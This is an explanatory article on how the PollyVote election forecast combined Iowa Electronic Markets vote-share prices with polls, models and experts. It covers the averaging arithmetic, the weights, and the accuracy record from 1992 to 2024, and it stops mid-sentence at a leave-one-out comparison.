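# The Iowa Electronic Markets in the PollyVote combined election forecast

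## The Iowa market, the PollyVote and the case for averaging forecasts

The PollyVote is a research project that has forecast US presidential elections since 2004 by averaging the results of several forecasting methods. J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School and the editor of a handbook on forecasting, started it in March 2004 with two political scientists, Alfred Cuzán of the University of West Florida and Randall Jones of the University of Central Oklahoma. Andreas Graefe joined in 2007, helped launch the project's website before the 2008 election, and has since written or co-written most of its papers. The name plays on "poly", meaning many, and "politics". The mascot is a parrot because the method mainly repeats and combines information from other sources.

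Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, in October 2004 that the project was partly meant to show corporate managers that forecasting research is useful in practice. Two weeks before that year's election, the PollyVote average was 51.8% for President George W. Bush, lower than the forecasts from its statistical models and higher than those from the experts and the Iowa market.

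In 2004 and 2008 the PollyVote forecast had four components, according to its website: polls, econometric models, expert judgment and prediction markets. The team first averages the forecasts within each component, then averages the components. The models are equations, mostly by academics, that predict the vote from factors such as economic growth and the president's approval rating. The experts are mainly election scholars whom the team surveys. For the market component the team used the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), a small exchange at the University of Iowa where people trade contracts on election results.

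All four components had to forecast the two-party popular vote, which is a major-party candidate's percentage of the votes cast for the two major parties. For example, a candidate with 48% of all votes, facing an opponent with 46%, has 48/94 of the two-party vote, or 51.1%. The calculation does not include the Electoral College, which decides the presidency.

### Two kinds of Iowa contract

The IEM began as the Iowa Political Stock Market, in time for the 1988 election. About 100 investors from across the University of Iowa campus took part, and the university says their prices came closer to the popular vote than most polls did. Traders invest small amounts of real money, between $5 and $500 each in 2000.

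The exchange offers two kinds of contract for presidential elections. One is the vote-share contract, which pays $1 times a candidate's share of the combined Democratic and Republican vote, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus 1996 Presidential Election Vote-Share Market*. A contract on a candidate with 32.4% of that vote therefore pays 32.4 cents. The 2024 contract has the same terms, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information*. PollyVote's page *Iowa Electronic Markets* mistakenly gives the payoff as one dollar per percentage point instead of one cent.

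This payoff makes the price a forecast. Someone who expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote expects to gain two cents by buying at 50 cents, and to lose by buying at 54. The exchange itself takes no position because it issues contracts only in complete sets, at a price equal to what the set is certain to pay, according to the trader's manual (Iowa Electronic Markets, *Objects Traded in the IEM*). With two candidates that is $1, since their vote shares must add up to 100%.

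The only relevant change in the terms came in 2000, when, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus* for that year, the vote-share contracts paid on a three-party vote that included the Reform Party. Prices that year were therefore forecasts of a slightly different quantity from the two-party vote that the PollyVote predicts. If the Reform candidate takes 1% of the three-party vote, a major party with 50% of it has 50.5% of the two-party vote.

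A winner-take-all contract pays $1 if its candidate receives the most popular votes and nothing otherwise, so its price is a forecast of the probability that the candidate will win the popular vote. The *IEM Prospectus* for the 2000 winner-take-all market states that the Electoral College result does not affect the payout of these contracts either. Al Gore won more votes than Bush that November but lost the presidency, and the contract on the Democratic nominee paid $1.

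*More on the Iowa Electronic Markets*, a post by Daniel (2004) on the blog Crooked Timber, gives two prices for the Democrat, John Kerry, on September 8, 2004. His winner-take-all contract was at 45.4 cents, which implied a 45% chance of getting the most votes, and his vote-share contract was at 49.1 cents, which implied 49.1% of the two-party vote. The gap between the two scales was wider by late October. Bush's winner-take-all contract closed at 61 cents, according to *Online exchanges let political junkies bet on candidates they think will win*, an article in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, but nobody was forecasting that he would get 61% of the vote.

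The PollyVote needed the vote-share price because a chance of winning cannot be averaged with polls and models that predict vote shares. Converting one into the other takes an extra assumption about how uncertain the result is. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a 61% chance of winning corresponds to an expected 50.3% of the vote with a standard deviation of one point, and 50.8% with a standard deviation of three. The Kerry prices show how far off such a conversion can be. With a standard deviation of three points, an expected share of 49.1% corresponds to a winning chance of about 38%, well below the 45% in the winner-take-all market. To reconcile the two prices, which were recorded eight weeks before the election, the standard deviation would have to be nearly eight points. Daniel, using a more elaborate option-pricing calculation, concluded that the winner-take-all contract was too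 expensive.

Most betting markets price only the winner. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Combining Forecasts* (2013) that when the team later assembled data for the six elections from 1992 to 2012, the Iowa vote-share market was the only suitable prediction market it had.

### Why averaging reduces error

Graefe and colleagues define two errors, and the case for averaging rests on the difference between them. Let A be the actual result and F₁ to F_N the individual forecasts. Then:

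- typical error = (|F₁ − A| + … + |F_N − A|) / N
- combined error = |(F₁ + … + F_N) / N − A|

The typical error is the average miss of the individual forecasts, with every miss counted as a positive number. It is also the miss to expect from picking one forecast at random. The combined error is the miss of the forecasts' average. Forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low when they are averaged, so the combined error can never exceed the typical error. It is smaller whenever forecasts fall on both sides of the result, which is called bracketing.

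Their example comes from 2012, when Barack Obama won 52.0% of the two-party vote. A model by Alan Abramowitz had predicted 50.6% and one by Carl Klarner 51.2%, which were too low by 1.4 and 0.8 points. The typical error was 1.1 points, and the average of the two forecasts, 50.9%, was off by the same amount. Averaging gained nothing over a random pick, except that it removed the risk of picking the worse model. A third model, by Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, had predicted 52.6%, which was 0.6 points too high, so the result fell between this forecast and Abramowitz's. The typical error of those two was 1.0 points, but their average, 51.6%, was only 0.4 points off, which is 60% less than the typical error and closer than either model.

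The same three forecasts allow two more combinations, which the table adds to the published pair.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error (points) | Combined error (points) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6 and 51.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 50.6 and 52.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 51.2 and 52.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 86% |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.5 | 43% |

The last two rows show that adding a forecast can make an average less accurate. The average of all three models beats the typical model and, in this case, narrowly beats the best one. But adding the 50.6 to the average of 51.2 and 52.6 raises the error from 0.1 to 0.5 points, while adding the 52.6 to the two lower forecasts cuts it from 1.1 to 0.5. Averaging guarantees only that the error is no larger than that of the typical forecast included, so whether another forecast helps depends on the ones already in the average.

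Even if the PollyVote was more accurate than the Iowa market alone, including the market may not have made the combined forecast more accurate, because the other components might have done just as well by themselves.

The average is also not guaranteed to be as accurate as the best individual forecast. Graefe and colleagues show that the average of two forecasts beats the better one exactly when the two bracket the result and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the errors are a and b in opposite directions, with b the larger, the average misses by (b − a)/2, which is less than a only when b is less than 3a. The errors in the 2012 pair were 0.6 and 1.4 points, within this limit. If the worse model had missed by 2.4 points, the average would have been off by 0.9 points, more than the better model's 0.6.

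All of this applies to numbers only. Two forecasts that simply name a winner cannot lie on either side of the right answer.

### The error measures

The project's papers measure accuracy by the absolute error, the distance between forecast and result regardless of direction. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages these errors over a set of days or elections, in percentage points of vote share. Any share one candidate gains comes from the other, so an error of one point in vote share is an error of two points in the lead. Errors in vote share therefore look smaller than the polling errors newspapers usually report, which tend to concern the lead.

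Many of the published comparisons use percentages instead. The error reduction is the error of a comparison forecast minus the error of the combined forecast, divided by the error of the comparison forecast. The comparison can be with the typical error, as in the table, or with a single component such as the Iowa market. For the mean error reduction (MER) in one election, Graefe and colleagues average both errors over the last 100 days of the campaign and then compute the percentage. The MER over several elections is the simple average of their percentages.

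A negative MER means that the combined forecast did worse. The measure gives an election with tiny errors as much weight as one with large errors, and it limits gains to 100% but does not limit losses. If the combined forecast halves the market's error in one election, from 0.4 to 0.2 points, and raises it by half in another, from 2.0 to 3.0, the MER is zero. But the combined forecast's MAE is 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the market. With only a handful of elections to average, the two measures can easily give different impressions of the same record.

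### Why a market looked like a good addition in 2004

The founders did not have to guess whether averaging works in general. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, a review that came out three years before the project began, had collected 30 comparisons from fields such as economics, company earnings and weather. Equally weighted averages had 12.5% less error than the typical individual forecast, with gains ranging from 3% to 24%. From that review Graefe and colleagues take three conditions under which averaging should help most: several forecasts from sound methods are available, they rest on different methods and data, and it is uncertain which will be the most accurate. (Armstrong's own summary puts it a little differently, and adds the wish to avoid large errors.)

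One simple reason to include the Iowa market was that it gave the PollyVote a fourth method. Armstrong advised combining five or more methods where feasible, because five usually provide most of the gain from combining. Even four was unusual, as none of the 30 earlier studies had combined that many different methods.

Combining different methods matters because forecasts made in the same way tend to miss in the same direction, and then they don't bracket the outcome. Armstrong cites a study of company earnings by Lobo and Nair, in which averaging two sets of analysts' judgments reduced error by 0.6% and averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, while averaging one of each reduced it by 5.2%. Markets and polls also use different methods. A poll asks people how they would vote today, while a trader bets on what will happen in November and can use any relevant information,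 including news that no economic model contains. But traders also look at polls, so the market's errors were unlikely to be independent of the polls' errors. Armstrong had warned that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so.

In 2004 the team had no strong evidence about which method was best. The IEM's director, George Neumann, told the Post-Gazette that the market was "about twice as accurate as polls", but the record then in circulation was more modest. *The Iowa political futures market*, a blog post by Levine about the California governor's race, cites a paper by Joyce Berg and others in which the market had beaten the polls in 9 of 15 elections, with an average error of about 1.5%, compared with 2% for the polls. A fair coin comes up heads at least 9 times in 15 about 30% of the time, so the count alone proves little, though the smaller average error is somewhat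 better evidence.

Graefe and colleagues report that Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared Iowa prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) objected that a raw poll is not a forecast, because early leads tend to shrink. Once they adjusted the polls for this, the polls beat the market.

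The founders would have had little reason to average forecasts if they had known that the market was the best method and that the others would rarely miss the result in the opposite direction. Graefe and colleagues name this as the only exception to their advice to average. The team did not know this, so it gave the market the same weight as each of the other three components.

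## Turning Iowa prices into a component and setting its weight

The PollyVote team took each Iowa vote-share contract's last traded price of the day, rescaled the two parties' prices to total 100, averaged the rescaled prices over seven days, and then averaged the result with the forecast's other components. *Accuracy of Combined Forecasts for the 2012 Presidential Election* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) describes the daily price and the weekly average, and PollyVote's page on the exchange describes the rescaling.

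The exchange sells complete sets of contracts for $1, so whenever the two prices add up to more than that, a trader can profit by buying a set and selling both contracts, which pushes the total back down. Small gaps remain because the last trades in the two contracts may be hours apart. On October 30, 2012, for example, the winner-take-all contracts were trading at 63.8 cents for Obama and 38.9 cents for Mitt Romney, according to the University of Iowa's *Iowa Electronic Markets sees Obama winning popular vote* (2012). Dividing by the total of 102.7 cents lowers Obama's price to 62.1 cents. Vote-share prices need the same correction, which would also take the Reform Party out of the three-party prices of 2000.

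Here is the whole procedure with invented numbers. The day's last trades are 52.5 cents for the incumbent party and 48.5 cents for the challenger, a total of 101.0, so the incumbent's rescaled price is 52.0. Over the week the rescaled prices are 52.0, 52.2, 51.8, 54.6, 52.4, 52.1 and 51.9. Their average, 52.4, is the market component on the seventh day. With polls at 50.6, models at 49.8 and experts at 51.2, the combined forecast is

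(52.4 + 50.6 + 49.8 + 51.2) / 4 = 51.0.

The other three components average 50.5. The market's forecast is 1.9 points higher, which raises the combined forecast by a quarter of that gap.

### The seven-day average

The weekly average guards against price moves caused by information cascades, in which traders buy only because they see others buying, and by traders who deliberately push a price up for a short time. Small markets with little trading are more vulnerable to both. *Iowa Electronic Markets: Forecasting the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Gruca and Rietz, 2024) describes that year's vote-share market as thinly traded. In a thin market, the last price of the day may come from one small order.

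In the invented week, the price jumped to 54.6 on the fourth day and then fell back. If the raw price had been used and the other components were unchanged, the combined forecast that day would have been 51.55. Each day counts for a seventh of a seven-day average, so a jump of 2.5 points adds less than 0.4 points to the market component and less than 0.1 to the combined forecast.

The drawback is that the component responds slowly. On the seventh day the market is back at 51.9, but the component is still at 52.4 because the spike is still in the window. If the jump had reflected real news and the price had stayed up, the component would have needed a week to catch up. A median would have handled this spike better, because the middle value of the seven is 52.1 whether the odd day is at 54.6 or 64.6.

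Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) compared the weekly average with the original daily prices over the last 100 days of six campaigns. The weekly average had 1% more error in 1992, but its error was lower by 17% in 1996, 18% in 2000, 21% in 2004, 4% in 2008 and 3% in 2012, for a mean reduction of 10%. *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) reports a reduction of only 1% for 2016, which lowers the mean over seven elections to 9%.

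The weekly average reduced the market component's error in six of the seven elections, but only slightly. The market's average error from 1992 to 2012 was about 1.3 points, so a 10% reduction lowers the component's error by little more than a tenth of a point, and the error of a four-part average by at most a quarter of that. Most of the gain comes from three consecutive elections, two of which the team reconstructed after the fact.

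The tiny gain from weekly averaging in 2016 is to be expected. Iowa prices overstated Hillary Clinton's share throughout the last 100 days, so the daily errors all ran in the same direction and averaging could not cancel them.

### Why methods, and not single forecasts, count equally

The PollyVote gives equal weight to each method rather than to each forecast. For 2012, Graefe and colleagues (2014) collected figures from five poll aggregators, one market, about 14 experts and 14 econometric models. In a flat average of these roughly 34 forecasts, the Iowa market would have counted for about 3%, the polls for 15%, and the experts and econometric models for 41% each. Including the index models, which score the candidates on things like biography, leadership and ability to handle issues, would have lowered these shares further. Under the two-step rule, the market got 20%, as much as all 14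 econometric models together.

The team's reason is that similar forecasts contain much of the same information. Most of the econometric models use much the same data, so a fifteenth model would add little information but would still reduce the market's weight in a simple average. The 2013 study cites some evidence for this from economics. Batchelor and Dua (1995) combined pairs of forecasts from 22 US forecasters and found that this reduced error by 2% when the forecasters' methods were most similar and by 21% when they were most different.

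The weights still depend on what the team counts as a separate method. Until 2012 the team put index models in the same component as econometric models. Giving them their own component cut the market's weight from 25% to 20%. Graefe and colleagues found that the five-component forecast had less error in 2012 than a version that kept all models together, at every horizon they checked. It also predicted the correct popular-vote winner on all 675 days, compared with 95% of days for the other version. The index models were the least accurate component over 2012 as a whole, so they seem to have helped because their errors differed from those of the other methods. The comparison covers only one election, though, and the team made it afterwards.

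### The market's weight by election

The market's weight has fallen with almost every revision of the formula. The table gives the weights in the reconstructed forecasts for 1992 to 2000 and in the live forecasts from 2004 on.

| Election | Components | Weight of the Iowa market |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, 1996, 2000 | polls, models, market | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2004, 2008 | polls, models, market, experts | 1/4 (25%) |
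| 2012 | polls, econometric models, index models, market, experts | 1/5 (20%) |
| 2016 | the 2012 components plus citizen forecasts | 1/6 (17%) |
| 2020 | polls, models, expectations, naive forecasts | 1/24 (4%), if two markets shared the slot |
| 2024 | polls, models, expectations, naive forecasts | 1/24 (4%) |

The reconstructed forecasts have only three components because the team's expert surveys began in 2004. The 2013 study recalculated the 2012 forecast with the original four components, so the market's weight for that year is 25% in the study but was 20% in the live forecast.

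In 2016, PollyVote added citizen forecasts, which come from surveys that ask people who they expect to win. Three of its six components (markets, experts and citizens) then measured expectations, and they made up half of the forecast. After that election, the team merged the three into a single "expectations" component to avoid giving such forecasts too much weight, according to PollyVote's *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*. The team also added naive forecasts, which assume, for example, that the vote will split evenly. In *Embrace the differences*, Graefe (2023) supports the general approach with evidence from PollyVote's own record that combining works best when the forecasts are diverse.

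The new structure has four components, and betting markets are one of three parts of the expectations component, so their weight is a third of a quarter, or 1/12. If the IEM shared that weight in 2020 with PredictIt, another real-money exchange, each had 1/24, half of what the IEM would have had as the only market.

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) lists every input as of October 8, so the weight of the Iowa price can be calculated. The specification was the same as in 2020. The slot containing the IEM, now called "crowd", was 52.2% for Kamala Harris, exactly the mean of the IEM at 53.4% and Polymarket, a much larger betting site, at 51.0%. A third source, the forecasting site Metaculus, supplied only an Electoral College forecast. Averaging the crowd's 52.2 with the citizens' 49.5 and the experts' 52.0 gives 51.2 for expectations. Averaging that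 with polls at 51.5, models at 50.4 and naive forecasts at 49.9 gives the published 50.8. The Iowa price therefore had a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/24.

At that weight, the market has little effect on the combined forecast. The IEM was 2.4 points higher on Harris than Polymarket, but replacing its price with Polymarket's would have lowered the combined forecast by only 0.1 points. The PollyVote also published a separate Electoral College forecast in 2024, in which the IEM had no weight.

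### The argument over equal weights

After several elections the team had the track record it lacked in 2004 and could in principle have given the better methods more weight, but there were far too few elections to estimate those weights reliably. By 2012 all four original components had been available for only three elections. Because the four weights must add up to 100%, only three need to be estimated, so a formula could fit all three results perfectly and still be useless for the next one. The hundreds of daily forecasts don't help much, because every forecast in a campaign predicts the same result.

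Research on other kinds of forecasts also supports using a simple average. The 2013 study cites Stock and Watson (2004), who compared ways of combining economic forecasts for seven countries from 1959 to 1999. Methods that relied heavily on past performance did worse than the simple average. Smith and Wallis (2009) explained that errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it. Their result supports the simple average if the best possible weights are close to equal and there are many forecasts.

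The second of these conditions holds when the team averages 14 models, but not when it averages four to six components. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues say that estimated weights might be useful when a forecaster has a few forecasts of very different accuracy and a large sample to learn from. The PollyVote has few forecasts, and perhaps they differ enough in accuracy, but it doesn't have a large sample of elections, and the case for equal weights across components rests mostly on that shortage.

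The most direct test in election forecasting involves Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging (EBMA), which weights forecasts by their past performance. It centers a bell curve on each model's forecast, mixes the curves, and chooses the weights under which the mixture would best have predicted earlier results. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012), in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, applied it to six econometric models of presidential elections. Over the nine elections from 1976 to 2008, EBMA's error was 34% lower than the typical model's.

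A simple average also beats the typical model. Graefe calculated that EBMA had 18% more error than the simple average of the same forecasts. Together the two figures imply that the simple average was about 44% better than the typical model, without any estimation. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, reanalyzed and extended the election study and put EBMA's disadvantage at 33%. In economic forecasting they found a gap of 5%, with the simple average ahead in four of five earlier studies.

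EBMA's developers, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, accept part of the criticism. In *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* (2015), they agree that the method can give models the wrong weights when there are many models and few past results. They added a "wisdom of the crowds" parameter, which guarantees every model a minimum weight and so moves the weights closer to equality. The change improved the method's forecast of the 2012 election.

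These studies concern weights for models within one component. They don't estimate how much weight the Iowa market should have had relative to polls and experts, so they are only indirect evidence on that question.

The team also argues that past accuracy is a poor guide to future accuracy. Graefe and colleagues (2017) report a negative correlation between the two for six econometric models from 1976 to 2012, meaning that models that did well in one election tended to do badly in the next. They found the same for the PollyVote's six methods, with a correlation of -0.4 between accuracy up to 2012 and accuracy in 2016. But six data points are weak evidence, and a good part of that correlation comes from the Iowa market's large error in 2016. Without the market, the correlation calculated from their published forecast errors is about -0.2.

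The PollyVote team considers fixing the weights before the campaign more important than getting them exactly right, because a forecaster who can change them later may do so to favor a preferred result. This is a good argument for a fixed rule, but the rule need not be equal weights. The team could instead announce in advance that polls and markets will count for more as the election approaches.

After the 2012 election, Graefe and colleagues (2014) wrote that the PollyVote would have to give polls and markets more weight to improve its short-term forecasts, since both are usually accurate just before an election, and that the team would work on this for 2016. The 2012 results gave little reason to raise those weights early. From October 1 to the eve of the election, the average error was 1.48 points for polls, 1.21 for the market, 1.15 for experts and 0.74 for index models. The market and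 the index models did best only in the last few days.

The 2016 formula kept equal weights. In *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election*, Graefe, Jones and colleagues (2016) repeat the general case for equal weights and do not mention the plan, although they note that a method that works well 100 days before an election may work less well at 30 days. The researchers may have kept equal weights because they care more about early forecasts, which people can still act on, than about the final ones.

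The choice made almost no difference on September 7, 2016, the date of that paper's forecast. The components had Clinton at 52.1% (polls), 51.9% (citizens), 52.7% (market), 53.5% (experts), 49.6% (regression models) and 53.7% (index models). Their mean is 52.25%, and rounding can't explain why the paper gives 52.4%. Counting the market twice would have raised the mean by less than 0.1 points, because the market was close to the average of the others. The weight matters when the market is far from the other components, as it was later in that campaign. The market then missed by more than any other component, so extra weight would have made the combined forecast worse.

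## How the combined forecast compared with the Iowa market alone, 1992 to 2024

From 1992 to 2012, the PollyVote was slightly more accurate on average than the Iowa market, although each was more accurate in three of the six elections. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues calculated both forecasts for each of the last 100 days of every campaign. The PollyVote had 7% less error than the market's seven-day average and 16% less than its daily prices.

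The team reconstructed the forecasts for the first three elections and recalculated the later ones with a uniform procedure, so the later forecasts differ slightly from those the website published at the time. To avoid hindsight, the team converted each day's poll average into a forecast with an equation fitted only to earlier elections, starting with 1952. The reconstruction does not seem to have made the PollyVote look better, since it did 8% worse than the market's seven-day average in the three reconstructed elections and 23% better in the next three.

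The PollyVote's lead over individual polls, models and experts was much larger than its 7% lead over the market. Its error was 59% lower than the typical poll's, 58% lower than the typical model's and 55% lower than the typical expert's. But these comparisons favor the PollyVote more, because a market price already combines the views of many traders, while the typical poll or model is a single forecast. When the forecasts within each method are averaged first, the PollyVote's gains fall to 49% over experts (in three elections only), 34% over models and 27% over polls, which are all still larger than its gain over the market.

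### Six elections, three wins each

The table gives the PollyVote's error reduction in each election, with a minus sign where the market did better.

| Election | Compared with the seven-day average | Compared with daily prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 27% | 27% |
| 1996 | −32% | −19% |
| 2000 | −19% | −2% |
| 2004 | 24% | 40% |
| 2008 | −30% | −27% |
| 2012 | 74% | 75% |
| Mean | 7% | 16% |

The 7% mean depends heavily on 2012. Excluding only that election lowers it to −6%, which would put the market ahead, and excluding only 1996 raises it to 15%. Both figures are simple averages of the remaining rows and do not appear in the study. For daily prices, the same calculation without 2012 gives 4%.

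The two columns also aren't fully consistent. In 1996 the seven-day average had 17% less error than daily prices, so a forecast with 32% more error than the average should have had about 10% more error than daily prices, not 19%. The 2000 figures have a smaller mismatch. Correcting both would raise the 16% to about 18%.

The PollyVote looks better when error is measured in points of vote share. In their chapter on the 2016 election, Graefe and colleagues put the average error from 1992 to 2012 at 1.0 points for the PollyVote and 1.3 for the market, a difference of about 23%. Since the 7% mean error reduction weights every election equally, the gap between the two percentages suggests that the PollyVote tended to beat the market by the most when the market's errors were large.

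Two of the combined forecast's losses to the Iowa market came in years when one component was far off. In 2000 the average of the models had almost three times the error of the combined forecast, and in 2008 the poll component had about twice its error. The study's likely explanation for 2008 is the financial crisis that began in mid-September. Voters moved toward Obama and stayed there, but the team's equation assumed, as usual, that part of a large lead would disappear.

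The PollyVote's lead over the market is clearer in predicting the winner. It had the right popular-vote winner on 97% of the 600 days, compared with 80% for the market's daily prices, and it was ahead in four elections and tied in two. In at least one election, then, the market had the smaller error but was more often wrong about who would win. This can happen in a close race. If a party gets 50.3% of the vote, a forecast of 49.8% is off by only half a point but predicts the wrong winner, while a forecast of 51.5% is off by 1.2 points but predicts the right one.

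The difference between 97% and 80% is about 100 days. These days come from at most four campaigns, and a market on the wrong side of 50% one day is often still there the next, so the days are far from 100 independent tests.

### The 2012 election

The PollyVote's largest win over the market was in 2012, and its advantage that year was not limited to the last 100 days before the election. Graefe and colleagues' review of the live five-component forecasts found that the PollyVote's MAE from January 1 to the eve of the election was 0.35 points, compared with 0.96 for the market. The market had the lowest error of any component, followed by experts at 1.03 and polls at 1.16.

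The PollyVote beat all of its components in each of the 11 months except November, when the market and the index models were slightly more accurate on five days. From October 1 on, the PollyVote's MAE was 0.60 points, about half the market's 1.21. Both forecasts were less accurate late in the campaign than over the full year, although forecasts normally improve as an election approaches. The PollyVote's final forecast gave Obama 51.0%, 0.9 points too low.

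The market was the most accurate component over the whole year but the least accurate in the last 100 days, the only period the main study covers. In that period, the PollyVote's gain over the market (74%) was larger than its gain over experts (72%), polls (63%) or models (37%). The election that turns the six-year average in the PollyVote's favor was thus one in which the market was relatively weak near the end, though its error was still only about a point.

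### The market's failure in 2016

In 2016 the market component missed by an average of 4.8 points over the last 100 days, compared with 1.3 points in the six earlier elections. It was by far the least accurate of the six components. Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote, but the market's forecasts for her averaged almost 56%. The PollyVote's error was 1.9 points, nearly twice its earlier average. *The 2016 PollyVote Popular Vote Forecast* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), a shorter analysis, also gives these errors for the market and the PollyVote.

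The PollyVote's error was 60% lower than the market's, mainly because the market was so far off. Citizen forecasts (1.1 points), econometric models (1.5) and polls (1.6) were all more accurate than the PollyVote that year. Five of the six components overestimated Clinton, so there was little bracketing. As a result, the combined forecast was only slightly better than the typical component, which missed by 2.3 points.

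Including this election's 60% error reduction with the six earlier percentages raises the mean reduction from 7% to 15%. Over all seven elections, Graefe and colleagues report an average error of 1.1 points for the PollyVote and 1.8 for the market.

They write that they can only speculate about why the market failed. They suggest that its traders, who tend to be well educated, fairly well off and interested in politics, may have disliked Trump and let this affect their bets. The evidence on who trades is a 1992 study by Robert Forsythe and others, which is too old to show what traders believed in 2016. Polls and experts also overestimated Clinton, by 1.5 and 2.1 points on average, so traders who relied on them would have overestimated her even without bias. About three points of the market's error would still be unexplained.

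Biased traders do not necessarily produce a biased price, because unbiased traders can profit by betting against them. According to the chapter, the Iowa market had little trading and capped each trader's investment at $500. This could explain why too few people corrected the price.

### 2020 and 2024

The evidence for 2020 consists of averages over several elections. Graefe (2023) found that the PollyVote's revised formula had an average error of 0.8 points in the five elections from 2004 to 2020. Graefe's 2024 forecast paper reports that citizen forecasts were the most accurate component over those years, with an average error of 1.2 points, so the Iowa market's average error cannot have been lower than that. But the market's 2016 error adds almost a full point to its five-election average, so we can't tell from these figures how it did in 2020. The team adopted the revised formula only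 shortly before the 2020 election, so the results for the four earlier elections are recalculations.

In the exchange's own record of its election-eve forecasts, Gruca and Rietz give an average error of 1.34 points for presidential vote shares since 1988, including 2020. The PollyVote's final forecasts missed by 0.3 points in 2004, 0.7 in 2008 and 0.9 in 2012. However, these figures cover different sets of elections, and most methods are fairly accurate by election eve.

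In 2024 both the PollyVote and the market wrongly predicted that Harris would win the popular vote. She received about 75.0 million votes and Trump about 77.3 million, which gave her 49.2% of the two-party vote. The table compares that result with forecasts from about a month before the election.

| Forecast | Date | Harris's share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa vote-share price | September 29 | 54.5% | 5.3 |
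| Iowa estimate from both markets | September 29 | 53.5% | 4.3 |
| PollyVote | October 8 | 50.8% | 1.6 |
| Iowa vote-share price | October 9 | 55% | 5.8 |

*Iowa Electronic Markets provide foresight on elections, valuable education to students* (Murphy, 2024) reports the last price, which shows that the nine days between the first Iowa price and the PollyVote forecast do not explain the gap. These errors are for single days, so they are not directly comparable with the 100-day averages for earlier elections.

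For the second row, Gruca and Rietz estimated a full range of possible vote shares from standing offers to buy and sell in both Iowa markets. The 53.4% that the PollyVote used for Iowa is closer to the average of that range than to the vote-share price.

For about a year before the June debate between Joe Biden and Trump, the vote-share market had already implied a Democratic lead of 5 to 10 points, or 52.5% to 55% of the vote. The polls showed a much closer race. At the end of September, the *New York Times* average had Harris ahead by 49% to 46%, or 51.6% of the two-party vote.

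Prices in Iowa's winner-take-all market also strongly favored the Democrats. On September 29, 2024, they implied an 85.7% chance that the Democrats would win the popular vote, compared with 72.7% on the same date in 2016 and 71.8% in 2020. The Democrats won the popular vote in both earlier years.

### How thin trading leaves a price wrong

Traders in the 2024 vote-share market exchanged only 3,772 contracts over 499 days, for a total of $1,948.75, or about $4 a day. The winner-take-all market had about 11 times as much trading.

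Traders could make little money by correcting the vote-share price. On September 29, the Republican contract cost 45.5 cents and would pay 50.8, so a trader who already knew the result would have gained 5.3 cents per contract. With the maximum stake of $500, that trader could have bought 1,098 contracts and made about $58 if the price had stayed the same. But 1,098 contracts was 29% of all those traded in the previous 16 months, so the price would almost certainly have risen well before the trader had bought them all. In the winner-take-all market, the Republican contract cost 14.3 cents and would pay $1, so the same $500 could have made about $3,000, again at a constant price.

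In a busy market, the $500 limit prevents one well-informed trader from correcting a price alone. It is very unlikely to have had that effect in the 2024 vote-share market, where $500 was a quarter of all trading to date. A lack of interest seems a better explanation, although the limit may have contributed by keeping larger investors away.

Thin trading can also leave the official price out of date, because it is the price of the last trade. Gruca and Rietz describe a case from August 28, 2024, in the busier winner-take-all market. One trader placed large orders for the Democratic contract at up to 10 cents above the going price and bought everything on offer. Other traders quickly exploited the mismatch with the Republican contract until no bids for it remained. New offers then returned to more reasonable levels, but the last-trade prices stayed out of line for some time.

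With enough active traders, a market can correct such a jump quickly. Gruca and Rietz studied the 2020 winner-take-all market in *Peering into the Black Box* (2023). In that market, 355 people traded about $71,500 worth of contracts. On October 15, 2020, one trader spent about $512 on the Democratic contract in 20 minutes and pushed its price from 78.2 to 85.0 cents. Within two hours, other traders were offering it at 77.7 cents.

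Many of the traders in that market made poor decisions, but the ones whose offers set the prices were more rational on average. A single trader, who made a total profit of $186.52, was mostly responsible for keeping the two contracts' prices consistent. A small market can therefore work well if a few careful people take part, but it has little protection if they lose interest. Consistent prices can also be wrong, since 54.5 and 45.5 cents add up to a dollar, and so do 49.2 and 50.8.

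Research on larger exchanges suggests that more trading might not have solved the problem. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on the IEM, PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Their abstract gives no rate for the IEM, and the rates do not measure errors in vote share.

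Clinton and Huang also found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges. In the inputs to the PollyVote's October 8 forecast, for example, Harris's chance of winning the popular vote was 86% on the IEM and 74% on Polymarket.

According to *The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025), written by a colleague of the two researchers, the pair found that markets with more trading were no more accurate after adjusting for the kind of event. Their comparison covers many kinds of bets, but for Harris's vote share, the busier market, Polymarket, was more accurate. Its 51.0% was 1.8 points too high, about a third of the error in Iowa's vote-share price.

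## What the average gained from including the market

To find out whether the Iowa market made the PollyVote more accurate, one has to calculate the combined forecast with and without the market and compare the two errors. This leave-one-out comparison takes only simple arithmetic. If the combined forecast P is the equal average of k components and M is the market's forecast, then

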